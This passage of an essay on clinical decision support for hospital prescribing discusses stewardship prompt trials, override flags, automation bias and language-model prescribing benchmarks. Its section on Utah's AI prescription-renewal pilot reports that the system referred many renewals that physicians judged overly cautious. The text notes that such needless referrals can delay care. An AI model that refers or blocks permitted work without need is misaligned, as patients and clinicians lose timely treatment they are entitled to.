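Physicians mostly declined the advice. Of the 4,718 patients whose orders triggered a prompt, they switched only 591 (12.5%) to standard treatment. The larger change was in what physicians ordered before any prompt appeared. They started 26.1% of patients on an extended-spectrum drug in the hospitals with prompts, compared with 35.5% in the others. If the hospitals with prompts had matched the 35.5% rate, about 2,150 more of their patients would have started on these drugs. By this rough calculation, nearly four-fifths of the reduction came from physicians' initial orders.

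Physicians who had seen the prompt a few times may have learned what it would recommend and stopped ordering the drugs that triggered it. But their hospitals also received monthly coaching calls, a site visit and teaching on how the estimates worked. Local stewardship teams could use feedback reports to follow individual clinicians' prescribing, including their responses to prompts. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the prompt's effect from that of the rest of the bundle. They suspect that the prompt played a prominent part, because prescribing fell within three months and education and feedback campaigns usually take longer. That is plausible, but the feedback matters for autonomy in any case, because a colleague could later see that a physician had declined a recommendation, even though declining it on screen was easy.

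The models also distinguished between patients less than one might expect from their 50 variables. They classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low risk, and fewer than 2% of those patients later had a culture that grew a resistant organism. A written rule recommending ceftriaxone for everyone without a known risk factor might have produced nearly the same prompts, although the trial did not test this. The models may mainly have added reassurance, since the physician saw an estimate for her own patient that took account of her hospital's cultures.

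Most refusals were also unnecessary in hindsight. Physicians declined the switch for 4,127 patients, and nearly nine in ten of them had no resistant organism, even if the group included every low-risk patient who had one. Physicians in this trial rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, although they could not have known this on the first evening and some will have had good reasons to refuse.

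### Three more infections

The INSPIRE researchers tried the same approach on other infections. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) describes a trial that ran alongside the pneumonia trial in the same 59 hospitals. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue* (2025) and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) each describe a later trial in 92 hospitals. All three trials kept the 10% limit and combined the prompts with education and feedback.

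| Infection | Patients | Reduction in extended-spectrum days of therapy | Time to intensive care | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 28.4% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Urinary tract | 127,403 | 17.4% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Skin and soft tissue | 118,562 | 28% | No evidence of inferiority | No evidence of inferiority |
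| Abdominal | 198,480 | 35% | Indeterminate | Noninferior |

The abdominal trial produced the largest reduction and the least certain safety result. The hazard ratio for transfer to intensive care was 1.10, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.23, so the data are consistent with either no change or a rate nearly a quarter higher. The researchers' conclusion that the prompts worked "without increasing ICU transfers" is too strong given that interval.

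In comments collected in the NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025), Joshua Brown of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center asks how well the intervention will scale. Shinya Hasegawa and Daniel Livorsi of University of Iowa Health Care want research into why the bundle worked. A hospital considering adopting it needs to know, because if coaching and feedback produced much of the effect, installing the software alone would achieve much less.

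### The judgement inside a 10% threshold

A threshold for a recommendation contains a judgement about harm, which a short calculation can bring out. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has a resistant infection. Let $C_{over}$ be the cost of giving broad treatment to a patient who does not need it, and $C_{under}$ the cost of giving standard treatment to a patient who needs broader cover. Standard treatment does harm only if the infection is resistant, so its expected cost is $p \times C_{under}$. Broad treatment does needless harm only if the infection is not resistant, so its expected cost is $(1-p) \times C_{over}$. Standard treatment is the better choice when

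$$p \times C_{under} < (1-p) \times C_{over}$$

Rearranging this gives $p < p^*$, where

$$p^* = \frac{C_{over}}{C_{over} + C_{under}}$$

If $p^*$ is 0.10, then $C_{under}$ must be nine times $C_{over}$. At a 10% threshold, one missed resistant infection therefore counts as much as nine needless courses of broad antibiotics. This weighting is inferred from the threshold, and the expert panel that chose 10% may never have compared the harms in these terms.

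A physician may disagree with the prompt because she thinks the estimate of $p$ is wrong, or because she accepts the estimate but weighs the harms differently. Suppose two patients each have a 5% risk of MRSA. One is a 40-year-old man who is sitting up and eating. The other is an 85-year-old woman with heart failure who would be unlikely to survive two days on the wrong drug. If missing the infection would be 30 times as bad for her as overtreating, the formula gives a threshold of 1 in 31, or about 3%. Her risk is above that threshold, so the broader drug is the right choice, and her physician can override the prompt while accepting the model's estimate.

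There is also a case for letting the hospital set the weights, because part of $C_{over}$ is the harm that resistance does to other patients, which a committee can judge better than a physician at the bedside. The committee might decide that 10% is too cautious. Gohil and colleagues say that a higher threshold could have been safe and more effective. A 20% threshold would imply a weighting of four to one.

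The exact threshold hardly mattered for most of the trial's patients. At a risk of 2%, standard treatment is the better choice unless a missed infection is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary broad-spectrum course. The choice of threshold affects treatment only for patients whose estimated risk is close to it, and the quality of the estimate matters most for them.

### What it takes to disagree with a model

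The woman who takes levothyroxine capsules was admitted with pneumonia. Suppose her physician also orders vancomycin, and a prompt like the one in the trial puts her risk of MRSA below 10%. The physician knows that a hospital outside the HCA system treated the patient for an MRSA wound infection in the spring. The trial's models used only information held within HCA's system, so the estimate does not reflect that infection. The physician has an excellent reason to override the prompt, provided she can tell what the estimate leaves out.

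A physician can read the criterion in a written rule and say why it does not fit her patient. To challenge a model's prediction in the same way, she needs to see the outcome it predicts, the facts that moved the estimate for this patient, and the records those facts came from. Recursive partitioning makes this fairly easy, because the software could print the series of answers that placed the patient in a group. Many newer models combine their inputs in ways that no one can explain so simply, and a physician who sees only a percentage has little basis for disputing it beyond her own unease.

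The threshold rule also depends on the model being well calibrated, meaning that about 8 in 100 of the patients it scores at 8% have the infection. If those patients really had a 20% risk, the software would be recommending narrow treatment for people well above the panel's limit, without anyone having decided to raise it. In the pneumonia results, fewer than 2% of the group labeled "below 10%" had a resistant organism, which is consistent with the label but does not establish whether an individual score of 8% was accurate.

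LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, set three conditions for AI that prescribes without a clinician approving each order. The first is calibration, and they cite research showing that neural networks are often badly calibrated and that language models in particular tend to be overconfident. The others are a traceable record of the reasoning behind each decision and a system that distinguishes two sources of its own uncertainty. When a case is ambiguous and the evidence supports more than one drug, they recommend showing the competing options. When the model has data on too few similar patients, as with a rare immune disorder, they want it to abstain, because any recommendation would lack a valid basis and a clinician might follow it anyway.

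### Wrong advice and withheld advice

Of the experiments on how clinicians react to wrong advice and to abstention, the closest to prescribing is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians in nine American states written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. The clinicians did three cases unaided and then six with an AI model's predictions. About half saw every prediction. For the rest, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

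The table gives the results for the predictions that were wrong, or that the software withheld.

| | Unaided | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is automation bias affecting treatment. Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra undertreatment, even though each clinician in that group had first ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction meant neither yes nor no. Some may still have read it as a "no", or given more weight to the conditions for which the model did show a prediction.

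Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to hospitals. Its abstention mechanism relied on the true diagnoses, which no real system has, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may account for part of the later decline. In an exploratory analysis, undertreatment under abstention rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

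The absence of a prompt was ambiguous in the pneumonia trial too. A physician who ordered vancomycin and saw no prompt might have concluded that the model's estimate supported her choice, and the estimate might indeed have been above 10%. But the check also depended on the indication she had picked, and about a fifth of the patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia had no antibiotic order marked for it. A brief notice that the software has made no assessment would remove that confusion, though Jabbour's results suggest that the wording needs testing.

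Estimates of automation bias in medical tasks other than drug choice vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias at a frequency of about 7%, counting errors that participants would probably not have made without the AI. The figures are not directly comparable, because the mammography experiment measured how often readers were still right.

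Similar experiments with pharmacists have examined a later step. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists verified pills with AI advice that arrived either alongside the clinical information or afterwards. Verification checks whether the patient is getting the right product, after the drug has already been chosen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If accepting a formulary recommendation on the order screen takes one click and declining it takes a paragraph of explanation, some physicians will accept advice they doubt. A hard stop makes declining take even more work.

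### How much caution prescribers want

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority, three-quarters of them physicians, about conditions for letting AI prescribe. About two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit it without a calibrated mechanism that halts uncertain cases and sends them to a clinician. In ambiguous cases, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options. In unfamiliar cases, more clinicians wanted the model to abstain (46.9%), though 36.9% still wanted to see the options. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should set the confidence threshold. Most preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or some other collective body, which is roughly how INSPIRE's 10% threshold was set.

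Even with such safeguards, few respondents wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's approval. Support was 5% or lower for every kind of new prescription and for refills of high-risk drugs. It reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex illness.

Most of the respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and the researchers expect that people with strong objections were more likely to answer. The questions were about software that issues prescriptions on its own, so the answers are a poor guide to how respondents would treat a prompt they could dismiss. The questions also described the escalation mechanism as calibrated, which is hard to achieve in practice. LaRocco and colleagues argue that a system meeting all their conditions would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous prescriber. Whether it would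 need approval as a medical device is a separate legal matter. The one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing that they know of fits this description. An algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, and physicians could veto its prescriptions.

A model that refers cases to clinicians can also refer too many. In January 2026 Utah began an outpatient pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, all for chronic conditions. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

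TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Of all cases, about 9% were therefore referred needlessly, and in about 6% the system recommended renewal on information that a physician found insufficient. Making the system less cautious would probably reduce needless referrals but increase recommendations based on too little information.

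Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing behind these figures, and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot because a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

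The state's AI office welcomes overcaution in a new system. This is easy to accept for a renewal, because the patient usually has some tablets left and a clinician has already chosen the drug. But on a ward at night, an unnecessary referral can delay a first dose. A hospital would need to decide how cautious the system should be separately for different drugs, much as in the threshold formula, counting delay among the harms.

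### Language models as prescription reviewers

Large language models are attractive for reviewing orders mainly because they can search the old letters that coded rules miss. Researchers have tested them mostly on general prescribing, without a particular hospital's formulary.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave 18 models and 27 hospital pharmacists the same 100 questions about faulty prescriptions. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. On the 51 single-choice questions, Grok 4 scored 94.1%, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.2%, and the most senior pharmacists 90.2%. Grok 4's lead over those pharmacists was equivalent to two questions. The models had a much larger lead on the questions with several correct answers, but there were only ten of these. Both groups did badly on questions that required a written description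 of the problem and a proposed remedy. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.43 out of 1 and the most senior pharmacists 0.32.

The questions came from textbooks, and the pharmacists took the exam closed-book, whereas at work they could look up a dose or call the ward. The results are good evidence that the models contain a great deal of pharmacological knowledge, but weaker evidence that they could replace a pharmacist's review.

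*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model system on the records of 277 patients in north-west England, with an expert clinician assessing the output. The system recognised every patient who had a medication problem and raised a false alarm for about 17% of those who had none. But it identified all the problems and the right remedies in only 46.9% of patients. On these figures, it would be more useful for deciding which orders a pharmacist should review than for deciding what to prescribe instead.

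*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on hospital prescribing, using 1,547 questions written from the records of 584 inpatients. Each question gives the patient's history and a timeline of results and treatments, and the model must pick the right drugs, doses and routes from a list of about seven options. A model scores an exact match only if it picks every correct option and nothing else.

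| Model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 16.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% |

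The paper's abstract gives 46.1% as the best exact match, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher in its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did come first on a measure that gives partial credit. Medical training helped little, as the scores of MedGemma and the two HuatuoGPT models show. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

The questions count whatever the treating clinicians ordered as the correct answer. Chen and colleagues used multiple choice because several drugs are often acceptable, such as metoprolol or carvedilol for heart failure, and they made the wrong options clearly wrong for the patient. That makes the scoring fair, but a formulary dispute is very often about two acceptable drugs, one of which the hospital prefers. A model could do well on these questions without being good at identifying the patients who need the non-preferred drug.

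The leading models also make mistakes that should worry a hospital. GPT-5.4 chose the anticoagulant enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the question, the models corrected 85.4% of their allergy errors, even though the repetition added no new information. An ordinary coded rule that compares each order with the allergy field would catch that enoxaparin order every time, which is a good reason to keep such rules as a check on any language model.

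## Exception flags and documented reasons

A prescriber often sees an exception flag while entering several other orders. If the flag reads only "nonformulary drug", she still has to find out what the hospital stocks instead, how long an exception would take and whom to ask.

### What a useful flag contains

For the woman who takes levothyroxine capsules, a better flag might look like this:

```
NOT ON FORMULARY    Levothyroxine capsule, 100 micrograms
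Alternative         Levothyroxine tablet, 100 micrograms   [Order tablet]
Delay               Capsules take 24 to 48 hours to obtain
Rule                Oral levothyroxine: tablets only
                    (pharmacy and therapeutics committee, March 2025)
Why                 Tablets suit most patients. This is not a safety warning.
To get the capsule  Give a reason below. The ward pharmacist will reply
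                    by 4 p.m. The patient may be able to use her own supply.
```

The rule line helps the physician notice when the software has applied a rule wrongly. In the tocilizumab example, the intensive care team could have seen that the order failed only because the software required haematology or oncology as the responsible service, and could have reported a faulty rule instead of arguing about the drug. The line explaining the rule's purpose matters because the same system also warns about allergies and interactions, so a hurried physician might think the capsule was dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies of overridden warnings, also recommends explaining why a warning has appeared.

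In a 2016 study of nonformulary warnings at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Her, Amato and colleagues suggest listing the formulary alternatives in every warning, though they offer this as speculation for others to test. The prompts at North Carolina listed alternatives and modestly improved adherence to the interchange protocol. Naming the alternative can also save a phone call. In its *Inpatient formulary assessment and updates*, Salem Health told clinicians to expect more alerts offering alternatives and fewer calls from the pharmacy about drugs it did not stock.

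A physician deciding whether to request an exception needs to know how long it will take and what will happen to the request. At UC San Diego, according to Martino and colleagues, pharmacists first look for a formulary alternative. If the committee has authorised them to make the change themselves, they substitute the drug; otherwise, they ask the prescriber to order the substitute. If there is no alternative, they can process the original order, provided it is clinically appropriate.

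Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, studied warnings about drug interactions, but two of their recommendations also suit formulary flags. They recommend that the warning display relevant results from the patient's record and let the prescriber act on it without leaving the window. The levothyroxine flag could therefore show the woman's latest thyroid results next to the button for ordering the tablet. Each addition makes the flag longer, however, and a physician who sees many flags may read only the top lines, which is why the alternative and the delay come first in the example.

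### Sorting 5,000 explanations

Between 2009 and 2012, prescribers at Brigham and Women's Hospital could type a comment when they overrode a nonformulary warning. A random sample of 5,000 overrides from those years contained more than 1,150 distinct reasons. Researchers grouped these into nine categories, and a pharmacist and a physician then classified the reasons with almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.989, where 1 is perfect). Reviewers could therefore sort the comments consistently, though this does not establish that the comments were true.

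The researchers used the categories to build an algorithm for judging whether an override was appropriate. They cut the 30 items in the first version to eight questions, then revised the questions after a multidisciplinary team reviewed them. With a general algorithm, a hospital doesn't need to write separate criteria for every drug not on its formulary.

Medical Algorithms' *Algorithm of Her et al for Evaluating the Appropriateness of Overriding* summarises the steps:

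- **Safety.** The override is inappropriate if the nonformulary drug is contraindicated for the patient or carries a significant risk, such as an allergy, an interaction or a worsening of the patient's disease.
- **The recorded reason.** The override is inappropriate if the reason is blank or too vague to assess.
- **Alternatives.** The override is appropriate if the formulary has no suitable alternative. If it has one, the record must explain why the prescriber did not use it.
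- **Previous use.** The override is appropriate if the patient was taking the drug before admission.

To decide whether an alternative is suitable, the reviewer can consider whether a drug has worked or failed for the patient before, its indications and contraindications, its side effects, its route and any specialist's recommendation. The criteria omit cost, though Medical Algorithms remarks that it seems a valid concern. The reviewer can therefore approve an override even if the drug costs many times as much as the formulary choice.

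The levothyroxine capsule would pass easily because the woman has no contraindications to it, was taking it at home, and did not do well on tablets. But if her physician overrode the warning and left the reason blank, her previous use of the capsule would count in favour of the override and the blank field would count against it, even though a written reason would not change the treatment. The algorithm thus assesses the quality of the record as well as the decision.

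Accepting every drug that patients were already taking at home is also lenient. An override that continues a drug that has stopped working could pass the algorithm and still be a poor choice for the patient.

### How many overrides were justified

Her et al. applied the algorithm to 206 overrides from 2012, randomly sampled from those for 11 nonformulary drugs. These drugs were chosen because the hospital used them most and spent most on them. Two pharmacists reviewed the patients' charts and judged 17.2% of the overrides inappropriate. That is about one in six, though the researchers round it to "1 in 5". Given the sample size, the true share for those drugs could plausibly be between about 12% and 23%.

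The most common fault was that the prescriber had not first tried a formulary alternative. How serious this is depends on the illness. A failed trial of the hospital's preferred heartburn drug does a patient little harm, but a failed trial of an epilepsy drug could lead to a seizure. Inappropriate overrides were also more common for drugs not taken by mouth.

Overrides with blank reasons were more likely to be classified as inappropriate, partly because the algorithm counts a blank or uninformative reason as a ground for that classification. This association is the finding most likely to lead a hospital to make the reason field compulsory. Some physicians who left the field blank may have had no good reason for the override, while others may have been too busy to enter one. A compulsory field would improve the busy physicians' records without changing their prescribing.

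In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) judged whether several kinds of override at a 793-bed teaching hospital were appropriate. They considered 82.5% of formulary-substitution overrides appropriate, almost the same as the 82.8% implied by Her's result. The figure was 98% for overrides of duplicate-drug warnings but only 2.2% for overrides of changes suggested because of the patient's kidney function. Clinicians at this hospital were evidently much better at recognising when a formulary substitution was unnecessary than when a kidney adjustment was necessary.

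The 82.5% and 82.8% results agree closely but are not independent, because the two research teams shared many members, including Her, and drew on overlapping years. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, cautions that Nanji's results come from one institution with an older, homegrown ordering system and may not apply to common commercial software. The data are also at least 14 years old. In outpatient care, Poly and colleagues report an earlier study by Nanji's team in which clinicians overrode 85% of formulary warnings, and reviewers approved only 57% of those overrides. Outpatient formulary warnings can reflect an insurer's list, so they may raise different questions from warnings based on a hospital's own formulary.

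### Why physicians ask for unlisted drugs

More recently, Nazar, Al Hail and colleagues (2023) studied physicians' motives in *Investigating physicians’ views on non-formulary prescribing*. They interviewed 13 senior physicians at Hamad Medical Corporation, Qatar's main provider of hospital care, who had all requested a nonformulary drug in the previous year. The physicians said they preferred formulary drugs when possible, mainly because patients could rely on the supply. One described a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who had tried several classes of treatment, some without benefit and one with side effects she could not tolerate, before an unlisted drug worked.

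Other motives fit less well in a clinical reason field. All the physicians described pressure from patients, including some who insisted on continuing a drug started at a hospital abroad. One physician estimated having to prescribe a nonformulary drug about 10% of the time because of this pressure. Another had spent 45 minutes persuading a patient that a requested drug was not yet suitable. Physicians also complained that the formulary lagged behind the evidence and wanted faster approval for specialists treating complex patients.

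These interviews probably make the prescribing look more careful than it was. Invitations went out on behalf of the organisation's director of pharmacy, and graduate pharmacy students interviewed the physicians, so the physicians had reason to present their requests as well considered. The sample also excluded anyone who had wanted an unlisted drug but given up. Still, several physicians admitted giving in to patients, which few would volunteer on an order form, especially one that lists only clinical reasons.

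Nazar and colleagues also summarise a 2001 Dutch study that compared formulary and nonformulary prescribing at three teaching hospitals. Nonformulary prescribing was associated with newly marketed drugs, drugs that patients had taken before admission, and classes where the formulary was especially restrictive. It was not associated with the physician's specialty or with patient characteristics. These associations suggest that hospitals should examine the formulary before blaming a group of prescribers.

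### What an override rate leaves out

Prescribers overrode about 61% of the nonformulary warnings in Her's study, according to Poly and colleagues, but most of those overrides appear to have been justified. If a hospital displays 100 warnings and the Boston proportions hold, prescribers accept 39 and override 61, about 50 with good reason and 10 or 11 without. These figures are approximate because Her's 11 drugs were not typical of nonformulary drugs in general.

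Her and colleagues reviewed only overrides, so they could not tell whether some patients had needed the drug that their physician gave up in response to the 39 accepted warnings. If a physician who did not want to argue moved a patient like the woman with the capsules to tablets, the warning would count as a success. Giving up a needed drug is the more worrying error for clinical autonomy, and a hospital can find it only by reviewing accepted warnings too.

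The same override rate can have different causes. Prescribers at one hospital might override 61% of warnings because the formulary lacks liquids for patients who cannot swallow tablets, while those at another might do it out of habit. If the rate falls, prescribers may have learned to choose the formulary drug when it is suitable, or they may have learned that exceptions are too much trouble.

An allergy warning is a false alarm if the patient does not have the allergy, but a formulary flag can be useful even when the physician is right to override it. The rule may still be right for most patients, and the flag prompts her to record why this patient is different. Nanji and colleagues nevertheless regard formulary warnings as good candidates for refinement, because most of the overrides were justified. Their argument is strongest where the software could have recognised the exception from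 the patient's record and skipped the interruption.

### Fatigue or disagreement

Hospitals commonly attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, the idea that clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. Alert fatigue is poorly measured. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave an operational definition, a criterion for deciding whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Most of the others reported counts, override rates or acceptance rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

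A count of alerts measures what might cause fatigue, while an override rate mixes the effects of fatigue with ordinary disagreement. Whether fatigue is the cause affects the remedy. Ray and colleagues reason that if clinicians dismiss every kind of warning at a similar rate, they have probably stopped distinguishing between them, and fewer, more specific warnings should help. If they wrongly dismiss one kind but respond sensibly to others, they may be misjudging that risk. Removing warnings could then be dangerous, and explaining the risk more clearly might work better.

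Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses. Suppose reviewers judge 85% of responses to a new formulary flag appropriate in its first three months. If the figure drops to 65% over the following year and stays there, the hospital could reasonably suspect fatigue, but it would still have to check whether the patients, the staff or the formulary had changed. A steady override rate of 60%, with most overrides justified, would not count as fatigue.

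The proposal is sensible but expensive, because someone has to read charts to decide which responses were appropriate. It also needs a baseline, which a hospital that has displayed the same flags for ten years may no longer be able to get. That hospital could still compare responses between types of warning.

### List, free text or nothing

Wright and colleagues give four purposes for recording an override reason. The reason documents that the prescriber knew of the problem, which may matter in a later malpractice claim. It can tell the pharmacist enough to avoid a phone call. Having to justify the decision may make the prescriber reconsider. Finally, the accumulated reasons can reveal faults in the warnings, which is a task for the committee's analysts. A single box doesn't serve both pharmacists and analysts well, because a pharmacist deciding about one patient needs detail and an analyst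 needs answers that a computer can count.

Free text gives the pharmacist detail but leaves the analyst with a lot to sort, as the 1,150 distinct reasons in Boston show. Wright and colleagues did not gather free-text reasons because their earlier work had found confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in such entries. They also cite studies in which prescribers who had to type something often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen.

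Reasons chosen from a list are easier to count, but the lists vary widely. Wright and colleagues collected 177 coded reasons for overriding drug-interaction warnings at ten American sites in 2016. Most sites offered fewer than ten, but one offered 100. Two sites required a reason for every override. At the other eight, prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides. List length alone cannot explain that range, because the sites with the lowest and highest rates each offered three choices.

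Three categories accounted for 78% of the reasons given: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Prescribers gave no reason for 29% of overrides, so these categories covered about 56% of all overrides, not the 78% stated in the paper's abstract. A single site that required reasons supplied about two-thirds of those recorded, so the totals largely reflect one organisation's habits and menu of reasons.

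Some answers were plainly wrong. Seven of the ten sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one list for every kind of medication warning. Prescribers chose irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, about 4% of the total. The share of careless answers is probably higher, since a physician who picks "will monitor" at random leaves a plausible record.

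Pharmacists also take shortcuts when documenting overrides. In the last three months of 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies in one American health system overrode 93,010 warnings about matters such as duplicate treatment, allergies and food. For 89.4% of the overrides, they chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons on the screen. Its position may have encouraged them, and the label was vague enough to cover studying the chart, phoning the prescriber or glancing at the warning. The pharmacists could add comments, but did so for only 78 of the 6,923 overrides of severe or contraindicated drug interactions. Neither these warnings nor those in Wright's study concerned formularies, but a formulary menu with a catch-all first choice would encourage the same behaviour.

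Even a reason that clinicians choose deliberately can be mistaken. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides in the Intensive Care* (2018) examines overrides at an academic medical centre where clinicians could choose one of six reasons or none. They chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined 93 of these and judged 61 (66%) appropriate, including 40 of the 48 allergy overrides but none of the 15 interaction overrides. Clinicians who chose a coded reason could not add a comment, so the reviewers had no further explanation beyond the chart.

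Recording a reason also does little good if nobody acts on it. Clinicians at that hospital had correctly rejected most of the allergy warnings they called inaccurate, yet only one of the allergy records was changed during the patients' stay in intensive care. The others could set off the same warning again. Wright and colleagues describe a similar problem with reasons such as "defer to pharmacist", which the ordering software does not necessarily send to a pharmacist, so the prescriber may wrongly believe that a colleague is checking the order.

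The evidence favours a short list written for the particular rule, with room for a sentence of explanation. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* cites earlier work in which customising the available reasons raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%. A required answer makes most sense when a named person will use it to decide something, such as whether the pharmacy should order the drug. For a switch between two companies' versions of the same tablet, the hospital would do better not to ask. (Whether the order should wait for the answer is a question of how firmly the software blocks.)

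### When the diagnosis unlocks the drug

A prescriber's stated reason is less trustworthy when only certain reasons will get the drug approved. Restricted antibiotics are a good test of this because many hospitals require prescribers to state what they are treating. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes an online approval system that required prescribers to select an antibiotic and an indication before receiving an approval number. The proportion of patients treated inappropriately with the restricted antibiotics ceftriaxone and cefotaxime fell from 50% to 27%.

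This is a large improvement, but the study had no comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time may explain it. Studies in the review generally called a prescription appropriate when the drug and its indication agreed with guidelines. If the assessor relies on the indication the prescriber entered, a change in what prescribers write can look like a change in how they treat patients. The assessor has to check the chart to tell the two apart.

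In the late 1990s, the rate of hospital-acquired infections at a university teaching hospital abruptly rose by 30% and stayed high. In *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections associated with the introduction of an antibiotic management programme*, Calfee, Brooks and colleagues link the rise to new controls on antibiotics. A pseudo-outbreak is an increase in reported infections without a real outbreak. In *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak*, Calfee attributes the increase to a change in the threshold for diagnosis and describes some of the diagnoses as "gray zone" calls.

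A likely explanation is that physicians who had to justify an antibiotic recorded infections that they would previously have left as suspicions. They were not necessarily lying, because a feverish patient with a hazy chest X-ray may or may not have pneumonia, and requiring a diagnosis on the form encourages the physician to name one. The hospital kept its antibiotic policy, which was reducing costs and easing the pressure towards resistance. The controls may therefore have been worthwhile even though they distorted the records, which would have misled anyone using them to count infections.

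Ordinary selection errors are easier to measure. *Detecting inappropriate total duration of antimicrobial therapy using semi-automated surveillance* compared the indication selected for an antibiotic with the diagnosis in the patient's record and found a mismatch in 68 of 400 cases (17%). Prescribers usually identified the right part of the body but chose the wrong condition, such as simple cystitis for a complicated urinary infection. Some selected treatment when they were giving the drug to prevent an infection. About half of these errors affected the assessment of whether treatment had lasted the right length of time, so an entry that is nearly right for the physician's purposes can still mislead an automated audit.

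Leaving out the indication is hardly better. *Documentation of antimicrobial indication and duration in electronic health records* reports that only 50 of 136 antimicrobial prescriptions at a rehabilitation hospital included an indication. No prescriber expressed doubt about the diagnosis in any of those 50 entries, although physicians often start antibiotics before they are sure of it.

Requiring prescribers to give a reason fills the empty fields but does not make the entries accurate, and it may make them less accurate when only some answers release the drug. A hospital can reduce the problem by accepting "suspected" as an answer and by letting prescribers say that none of the listed reasons fits. It can also compare a random sample of entries with the charts. If a qualifying diagnosis suddenly becomes more common after the hospital restricts a drug, the committee should check the charts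 of patients with that diagnosis before concluding that the hospital's patient population has changed.

### A model reason form

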